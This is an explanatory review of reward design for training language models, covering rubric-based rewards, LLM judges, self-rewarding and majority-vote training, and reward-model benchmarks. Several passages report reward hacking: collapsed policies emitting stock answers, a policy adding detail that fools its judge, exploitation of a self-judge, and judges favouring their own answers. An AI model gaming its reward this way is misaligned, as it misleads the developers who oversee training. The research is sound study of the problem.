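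In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to adding up points at all. In the shortened rubric, an answer that meets only the first criterion earns 5 points, as does one that meets only the second and third, though the two may differ greatly in quality. They instead use a method from exam statistics. A network reads each criterion and predicts how hard it is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward is then based on the quality implied by the whole pattern of marks. This method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying trait, which is doubtful for a rubric that covers both dosage and bedside manner.

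*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that a rubric's weights can come from its designers, preference data or adjustment during training. The paper also points out that criteria with equal weights don't necessarily have equal influence. Suppose a judge's graded scores for one criterion are 0.9 when an answer meets it and 0.1 when it doesn't, while the scores for another are 0.7 and 0.5. With equal weights, meeting the first criterion raises the reward four times as much as meeting the second.

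Exact weights have mattered less than having a broad range of criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the category labels, the trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Li and colleagues scored 66.2 without penalties and 63.2 with them. They attribute the difference to the judge, which is less accurate on negative criteria. Both results come from medical questions and rubrics written by models, which may be poor at anticipating faults.

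### Other design choices

A developer can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark from 1 to 10, instead of adding up separate marks. Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and the overall mark implicit aggregation, and the overall mark gave their best results. A judge that reads the whole answer can treat 780 as dangerous even where the weighted sum would still give the answer a high mark. Overall marking also takes fewer judgements. Sixteen answers with an average of 7.5 criteria each need 120 separate judgements, but only 16 overall marks. But nobody can see how the judge reached its overall mark, and the judge's own preferences have more room to affect the reward.

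In the same study, criteria written for a single prompt worked better than general ones. Four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did not cover what each question specifically required. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that a judge picked the better of two answers more often when it had human-written criteria specific to the question. General criteria can still cover what a specific rubric leaves out. Viswanathan and colleagues added one to every checklist, requiring a direct answer without off-topic material, after some models started writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself.

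A rubric can also change during training. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a fixed set of anchor criteria and lets a model revise the others as the policy changes. However, average rewards from before and after a revision are then no longer directly comparable.

Then there is the judge. Li and colleagues trained the same policy with four different ones:

| Judge | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 60.3 |
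| Qwen3, 30 billion | 62.3 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 66.2 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 66.4 |

They chose gpt-oss because the largest judge was several times slower. A rubric can make up for some of a small judge's weakness, but not reliably. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 22.0% when the judge marked without a rubric and 26.7% when it had one. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the rubric made no real difference (24.9% and 25.0%). Mahmoud and colleagues found that the cheap GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 83% of marks, while gpt-oss-120B agreed on 92%, so a developer who uses a cheaper judge accepts many more wrong marks.

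Repeated grading also takes a lot of computing time. Viswanathan and colleagues needed 92 hours on eight H100 chips to grade their training answers with 25 samples per criterion. Using five samples took 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, though the trained model became less reliable on the more ambiguous instructions.

### How much rubric training helps

Gunjal and colleagues report the best-known gains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using group-relative training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their main baseline, the same judge marked each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubric training raised scores over this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so the gains in percentage points are smaller.

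The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is stronger evidence than the larger one, on HealthBench, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key and its scores don't depend on the judge used in training. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers, and the policy had already learned to satisfy that judge. The baseline had also trained against GPT-4o-mini, but not on the kind of criterion-by-criterion requirements that HealthBench uses.

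Another experiment, which used HealthBench questions for both training and testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct mark | 23.9% |
| Direct mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

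Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than the reference-answer baseline, but the difference is 0.3 points. A developer who already has reference answers should therefore expect to gain about four points, rather than twelve, by turning them into rubrics.

Viswanathan and colleagues made the broadest comparison with reward models. They sampled two answers to each instruction, scored both, and used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring one. Only the source of the scores changed: a checklist marked by Qwen2.5-72B and small programs, the same Qwen judge without a checklist, or one of two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

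| Source of scores | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only source that didn't lower any score, and it did best on the first three tests, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. Skywork did better on the two tests of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is somewhat overstated. On IFEval, which checks answers with programs, the checklist gained only 0.1 points on the strict count and 2.3 on a more lenient one. The other four tests normally use GPT-4 models as graders. These come from a different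 developer than the Qwen judge, so they are reasonably independent of it but may share some of its preferences.

An example from the training data suggests why checklists helped. Asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, one model wrote a correct translation and another wrote a jumble of languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both 100 out of 100. With a checklist asking whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave them 95 and 0. Skywork had the opposite weakness and gave 33 and 8 to two good sentences containing the word "dense".

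Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with more than 10,000 rubrics but only about 5,000 examples. The model's average score on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. Without one test of how well a model judges writing, on which it gained 13 points, the average gain is 3.9. The evidence from automatic checks is mixed. IFEval fell by 1.9 points, while two other tests of following constraints rose by 4.5 and 6.1. The model also improved on competition mathematics but lost 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on a coding test. In an outside comparison, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found better open-ended writing and weaker instruction following.

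Some of these losses come from conflicts between rubrics. When Huang and colleagues trained only on creativity and empathy, the model's IFEval score fell by 5.9 points. They limited the loss by teaching instruction following first and creativity afterwards. They mainly compared the trained model with the untrained one, which can't show whether rubrics worked better than plain marks would have on the same examples.

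Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. HealthBench's standard grader, GPT-4.1 (*ClinConsensus*, 2026), and the judge used in training, gpt-oss, are both OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 had also helped write the rubrics and supplied answers for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning. On GPQA-Diamond the small model scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7, so it had become very good at HealthBench's style of medical answer without matching GPT-5's scientific knowledge. A more useful result for developers came from rewriting the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions while keeping the questions the same, which raised the HealthBench score of the model trained on them from 47.7 to 62.1.

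Longer answers explain part of the gains in some studies. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini judged the training answers and the larger GPT-4.1 graded the results. Two of the three policies improved their AlpacaEval scores by 49% and 69%, but correcting for length cut these gains to 23% and 33%. Training against a rubric doesn't always lengthen answers, though. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on expert-written criteria, and its rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became a third shorter. However, the paper measured this on the same prompts it had used to pick the best version of the model.

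Tests with answer keys provide the clearest independent evidence. Bhattarai and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The judge could consult source material that the model never saw. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics and also improved on four mathematics and science tests unrelated to the documents. The comparison is again with the untrained model, so it supports rubric training as a way to improve a model but doesn't show whether a simpler reward would have worked as well.

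## Using a model's judgement of its own answers as the reward

A developer who has no stronger model to act as judge can get rewards from the policy, or a copy of it, in four main ways. The model can choose between two answers, score each answer, or check answers against a rubric. The developer can also compute the reward without asking for a verdict, from how often the model's answers agree or how confident the model was in writing them.

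### Choosing between answers under written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harmful answers. The only human input on harmlessness was about ten written principles and a few worked examples.

Training has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers prompt it to criticise its answer under a random principle and then rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they train a model to imitate the final rewrites. In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a language model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better follows a principle. The researchers mix these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture, and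 use it for reinforcement learning. The language model makes its choices before reinforcement learning starts, so the policy doesn't grade itself during training.

To see whether models could make such choices, the team tested them on 438 pairs of answers in which the better answer was known. Large models chose significantly more accurately when they reasoned first, and came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Crowdworkers also found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels of harm. Some of this advantage probably comes from a change of instructions. The crowdworkers who labelled the earlier training data rewarded evasive answers, while those in the new evaluation were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The lower harm ratings are therefore weak evidence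 that a model compares answers more accurately than people do.

### Marking answers and training on the best and worst

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write answers and judge them. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then scores each one using a judging prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The updated model then writes and judges the answers in the next round. If the model gave four bicarbonate answers 5, 4, 4 and 2 points, only the answers with 5 and 2 points would enter the training data.

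After three rounds of training, Llama 2 70B scored above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and also became better at judging. However, a language model grades AlpacaEval, so the result doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the method works poorly for mathematics, and instead has the model judge individual reasoning steps.

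### Checking answers against a rubric

Moonshot AI used self-critique in a large production model, Kimi K2 (2025). For open-ended prompts, K2 writes several answers and compares them in pairs against written criteria, and the results become the reward. Moonshot also kept training K2's judging on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgement there would carry over to subjective tasks.

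A simpler arrangement uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. Another model first extracted a research goal, a rubric and a reference plan from each of a set of published papers. The model being trained sees only the goal, while the judge also sees the rubric and reference plan, which makes its task easier. For each of ten criteria, the judge lists which of seven general guidelines, such as being specific or having no overlooked flaws, the relevant part of the trained model's plan breaks. A criterion counts as met only if this list is empty. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan exceeds 750 words.

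### Rewarding agreement or confidence

The fourth design needs no judging prompt. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. Solutions with that answer received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. They then updated the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning and used the updated policy's solutions for the next round's vote.

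Confidence rewards don't even require a vote. One of them, self-certainty, looks at the probabilities the model assigned to every possible next token as it wrote an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. The reward is high when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. Other versions reward low entropy (little spread in the probabilities) or a high probability for the whole answer.

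Voting works only where a program can extract final answers and tell whether two of them match. It therefore suits competition mathematics much better than medical advice.

### What a majority vote reinforces

Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each. On the first it is right 60% of the time, and on the second 30%. On each question, one wrong answer accounts for most of the other attempts. The vote leads to these standardised rewards:

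| Final answer | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 attempts, +0.82 each | 3 attempts, −1.22 each |
| Common wrong answer | 3 attempts, −1.22 each | 6 attempts, +0.82 each |
| Another wrong answer | 1 attempt, −1.22 | 1 attempt, −1.22 |

The same numbers appear in both columns because the calculation doesn't use any information about which answer is right. On the second question, an answer key would have given the three right attempts +1.53 each, but the vote pushes the policy away from them. With only ten attempts, the right answer would win that vote by chance about 11% of the time.

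He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived where this leads. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, a round of training carried to its optimum changes the probability to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Real training moves only part of the way in each update, but in the same direction. With $\beta = 1$, the example develops as follows.

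| Round | First question: right | Second question: right | Second question: common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 80% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | 92% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% | 97% |

Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 45% to about 50%, while the majority answer stays right on one of the two questions. If three in every four questions were like the first, accuracy would rise from about 53% to 73%. Voting can therefore produce large gains when the most common answer is usually right, but in this calculation single attempts can never do better than the original vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that training converges on the most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

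He and colleagues checked the pattern by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, training made the model more likely to give its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its main answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Arguments for and against self-evaluation

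The main argument for self-evaluation is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In Countdown, for example, finding a way to combine given numbers to reach a target may take a long search, but checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, had models judge their own solutions to Countdown puzzles and integration problems without reference answers. When it also wrote its own practice problems, Qwen2.5 7B improved by 8% and overtook GPT-4o at integration.

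He and colleagues also found that self-checking on Countdown kept working for longer than an entropy reward. Around step 200 the judge's accuracy dropped as the policy began to exploit it, but then recovered and stayed above 50% while the policy's true performance kept rising. The instruction-tuned version of the model went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to over 80%. This supports self-checking where a check is short and mechanical, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model can recognise good medical advice.

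A second argument is that the judge can improve along with the policy. Yuan and colleagues argue that a frozen reward model trained on human preferences may limit progress, because it can't learn during training and may never exceed human performance. But a judge that changes can also get worse, and then there is no fixed standard to correct the policy.

The main objection is that the policy and the judge make the same mistakes. If the model that knows only the bicarbonate formula recommends the full dose in every attempt, the vote is unanimous, so training changes nothing and the error remains. When the model is right only occasionally, as on the second question above, training on the vote makes the right answer even rarer. Policies can also drift towards answers that easily earn a high reward, such as short ones when the reward is the probability of the whole text.

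### Do models favour their own answers?

A judge may also prefer an answer because it wrote that answer, which researchers call self-preference. Counting how often a model chooses its own answers can't establish this, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts independent "gold" judgements from the scores a model gives itself, and still finds some self-preference in both pre-trained and further-trained models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with known answers to identify the harmful cases, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer. These cases persist particularly on questions the judge answers badly.

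That finding could also arise because a model that can't answer a question may be unable to tell which of two answers is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control. They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured how likely the judge was to choose that one. They counted only the difference between the first probability and the second as self-preference.

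| Judge | Test | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.0% | +19.3 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. Judges varied widely. Some had no bias towards their own answers or a bias against them, while some larger models still had a substantial preference for their own. The last row is based on only 50 questions. The 2025 study had found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that this benefit was inconsistent and that reasoning made some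 Qwen judges worse.

For training, the third column of the table matters more than the fourth. A judge that picks the worse answer 40% of the time gives bad rewards, whether the cause is bias towards its own answers or other errors in judgement. In group-relative training, the policy writes every answer in the group, so an equal bonus for its own answers cancels out, but errors about which answer is best remain.

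### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition questions. On two of the sets, training with voting roughly doubled the original model's score, matching the peak results of training with correct answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, with 17,398 problems, the score at first rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers, and reached about 75% of what that training eventually achieved. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the score from training with correct answers kept rising.

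Agreement among the solutions, which the reward measures, suddenly jumped as accuracy collapsed, so the reward did not reveal the fall. KL divergence from the starting model jumped at the same time. The researchers read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. A model that always gives the same answer earns full reward because its solutions always agree. Training on a second dataset, MATH, led to the same collapse when it ran for more than two passes through the data.

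Later work reproduced the collapse on other models. He et al. tried five voting and confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. Performance declined slowly with the voting and self-certainty rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because a model can predict repeated text very confidently.

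In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model that had collapsed under voting still wrote mostly structured reasoning but then put a wrong stock answer in the final answer box. Its scores on coding and general knowledge hardly changed, so tests outside mathematics could have missed the failure.

Whether the model collapses also depends on the size of the dataset. In experiments by He and colleagues, models did not collapse when trained on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps, but did when trained on 512 or more. With very few problems, the model's answers to each one soon become unanimous, and the updates stop before it learns to give a stock answer to everything. This makes voting safer for adapting a model to a small, fixed set of questions than for general training.

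Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. Holding back 1% of the DAPO dataset, with correct answers, was enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the votes agreed. Taking all the votes from the original model, so that the policy could not influence them, made training more stable with similar results.

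### Why wrong votes can still help

The two-question calculation treats each question separately, but all questions share one network. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured the effect of this sharing in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In a typical batch, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from other questions. For 82% of the 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong, the whole batch's update still made right answers more likely.

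Wrong votes do little damage if their errors point in different directions and cancel out. To show this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct rewards in two ways and compared the resulting updates with the update from the uncorrupted rewards. In the table, 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated direction and −1 the opposite direction. Sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1.

| Wrong rewards | Errors at random | Errors that follow answer length |
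|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting scored 0.997 on the same model and gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of answers. Self-certainty scored 0.90, because it gives higher rewards to confident answers on every question. The same reasoning may explain the later collapse, since a stock final answer earns the reward on every question and the reward's errors no longer cancel.

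These measurements cover only early training, since Wilson and colleagues' main runs lasted about 20 steps. By then, rewards based on voting had already fallen behind rewards based on correct answers. On a standard mathematics test, the share of problems where the majority answer was correct rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that votes taken from the original model gave a much weaker push in the right direction. This complicates Shafayat and colleagues' advice to use such votes, which may make training more stable but learning slower.

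The choice of model also affects the results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on several kinds of problem. Only Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved with voting, although a general Qwen model improved at science for a while before collapsing after 500 steps. Using self-certainty as the reward led to collapse in every setting. A small Llama model could learn from votes after the researchers first trained it on written-out reasoning, and it learned more when they also trained it on mathematical text.

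Even a clear gain on a Qwen model needs a control. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute why the Qwen model improved, and one possibility is that it had seen the test questions before. Shafayat and colleagues used the same Qwen model, so some of the early improvement they found may have had little to do with the votes.

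### Self-grading checked by human experts

The co-scientist study is stronger evidence that self-grading can improve open-ended work, because people assessed the result. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare the original and trained models' plans for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's in 70% of comparisons. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2. The average mark rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

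The improvement was uneven. Experts preferred the trained model's plans 77% of the time for meeting the stated requirements and 73% for soundness, but only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility. The judge's weaknesses match this pattern. During training, it gave the plans increasingly high marks for saving cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used for the reward, rated them as getting worse.

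Most of the gain seems possible without a stronger judge. In a smaller experiment, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a copy of itself as the judge went from meeting 12.0% of criteria to 21.7%, as marked by Claude. With a 30-billion-parameter judge and twice as many training steps, it reached 23.3%. The rubric probably helped more than a stronger judge did, because it contained requirements drawn from a finished paper that the policy had never seen. Experts rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

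The main run also began to go wrong after about step 120. The judge's overall marks kept rising but diverged from Claude's, and later plans contained superfluous detail that may have fooled the judge. Goel and colleagues used the comparison with Claude's marks to select the version from step 100, which the experts then assessed. A developer training a frontier model would have no stronger judge for this check, and the paper concludes that human experts would have to do it.

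## Testing a reward's accuracy before training

Having human experts check a reward throughout training is expensive, so developers usually test it beforehand on answers whose quality they already know. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward scores the best answer highest. Guessing gives 50% when each item is a pair and 25% when each item has one right answer among four, so scores from the two kinds of test are easy to misread when compared directly. For example, 80% on pairs and 70% on four-way items are both 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

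The chance level also depends on whether the judge scores answers or compares them in pairs. A reward model scores all four answers, and a random scorer would rank the right one first a quarter of the time. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-way item into three comparisons and counts the item as correct only if the judge gets all three right, so a judge guessing at random would pass one item in eight.

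### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most widely used test of reward models. It covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better of two answers a higher score. Many of the pairs differ in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug in a program or an incorrect fact. However, the prompts came from existing tests of language models, so a developer could do well on it by training on similar material.

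Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder and use new prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot, and the team checked all of them for overlap with twenty common language-model tests. The team used a different method in each domain to establish which answers were right. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of the best reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

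| Domain | Prompts | How the team established the right answer | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | A vote among sampled answers, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
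| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers responded to an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | A manual check | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The precise instructions are constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". All four answers to each prompt come from the same model, so they are about equally good in other respects and the scorer has to detect whether each one meets the constraint. The ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't score red much higher than green.

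An average of 84.1 can therefore hide a serious weakness. A developer training a policy to follow exact formatting rules would get a reward that picks the wrong answer a third of the time. The 66.3 is uncertain by about seven points either way because it rests on only 160 prompts. A high safety score can also be misleading, because each safety item sets one full or partial refusal against three answers that comply. A scorer that favoured refusals would do well, and the test wouldn't reveal that it also favoured them on harmless requests.

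The current standings are hard to establish. In mid-2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a web page that collects reported scores, listed a variant of the same Skywork model at 86.5 and an unnamed entry at 92.1. It also listed a judge based on Qwen3.5 with a score of 71 on precise instructions. The general-purpose judges in the paper's table are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's strongest models would do.

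Scores on a public test can also rise because developers tune their models to it. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop occurs because random guessing earns a lower score on the new version. But scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, and the team suspects that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

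### Error rates of rubric judges

A rubric judge needs a more detailed test, because its reward combines many separate marks. Mahmoud and colleagues had several judges mark every criterion for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared the marks with the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, a false credit is a criterion that the judge marked as met and the panel didn't, and a false refusal is the reverse.

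| Judge | Agreement, medical | False credits, medical | False refusals, medical | False credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% |

The error figures are shares of all judgements, so the three medical figures in each row add up to 100%, apart from rounding. This makes the errors look smaller than they are. If the answers failed 70 of every 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini's 10.3 false credits would all fall on those 70, so it would wrongly credit about 15% of unmet criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B would wrongly credit 53%. A useless judge that marked every criterion as unmet would agree with the panel 70% of the time, more often than Qwen does. Agreement therefore means little unless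 the developer also knows how many criteria the answers meet.

GPT-4o-mini is also much worse on science than on medicine, while GPT-5 does about equally well on both, so a cheap judge that looks acceptable in one field needs to be tested again in another. A model's size doesn't reliably predict how often it agrees with the panel. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss agrees almost as often as the 120-billion-parameter version, and far more often than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

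### Why false credits matter more in training

On a fixed set of answers, a false credit and a false refusal of equal weight lower the score by the same amount. Their effects differ once training begins, because training changes which answers the judge grades. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers to the bicarbonate question contain a stock sentence about partial correction, and the judge wrongly accepts it as an explanation, so 5% of its marks on that criterion are false credits. Training reinforces the sentence, and if it spreads to 80% of answers, then without any change in the judge, 80% of the marks are false credits.

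Cases where the judge wrongly refuses credit tend to become rarer during training. If the judge rejects one correct way of explaining the partial dose but accepts another, the policy moves towards the wording the judge accepts. The policy loses some variety and learns more slowly, but its answers remain correct. The damage is greater when the judge rejects every correct version, because the policy then can't learn that criterion.

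When a criterion describes a fault, the error to worry about is missing that fault, because the policy then gets credit it hasn't earned. Mahmoud and colleagues later trained policies against GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120B, and the one trained against GPT-4o-mini gained much more undeserved credit.

### How well the panel matches human experts

All these error rates assume that the panel is right. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured the match with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria correctly.

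| Judge | Medical experts | Science experts |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members, individually | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The paper describes the panel's scores as within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tasks. The experts' marks confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge, but by only four to six points. They show no clear difference between gpt-oss-120B and the panel.

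Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of marks in the earlier test. That test used a different measure and different answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the models seem to agree with each other more than with people. Combining the three by treating a criterion as unmet only when all of them rejected it scored 80.5 and 80.3, no better than the best single member. The models may share mistakes, or the experts' marks may contain inconsistencies that no judge could match. In either case, 92% agreement with the panel doesn't mean that a judge is right 92% of the time.

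### Whether accuracy predicts results

A reward model's accuracy predicts fairly well how it will perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had the model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and had 113 reward models each choose the best answer. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the test results of the answers they chose.

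The team deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got more of their 16 attempts right, so the reward models had fewer wrong answers to tell from right ones, and the results were less informative. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong policy on easy prompts.

Accuracy predicted the results of the team's 17 reinforcement-learning runs much less well. Each run started from the same Tulu policy, which had an average score of 54.1. The best-of-16 and training columns below use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

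| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's family, with matching data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the policy's family, with other data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

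The benchmark identified the bad reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct, which is from a different model family than the policy, were the best at choosing among finished answers but among the worst for training. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks, so it isn't specific to theirs.

A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the same Tulu policy with three reward models. The policy started at 59.4 on the conversation test MT-Bench. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 66.5, raised this to 71.5, while the other two, which scored 65.6 and 62.9, raised it to 74.8 and 73.6. This is weak evidence by itself because the benchmark scores are close and there are only three runs.

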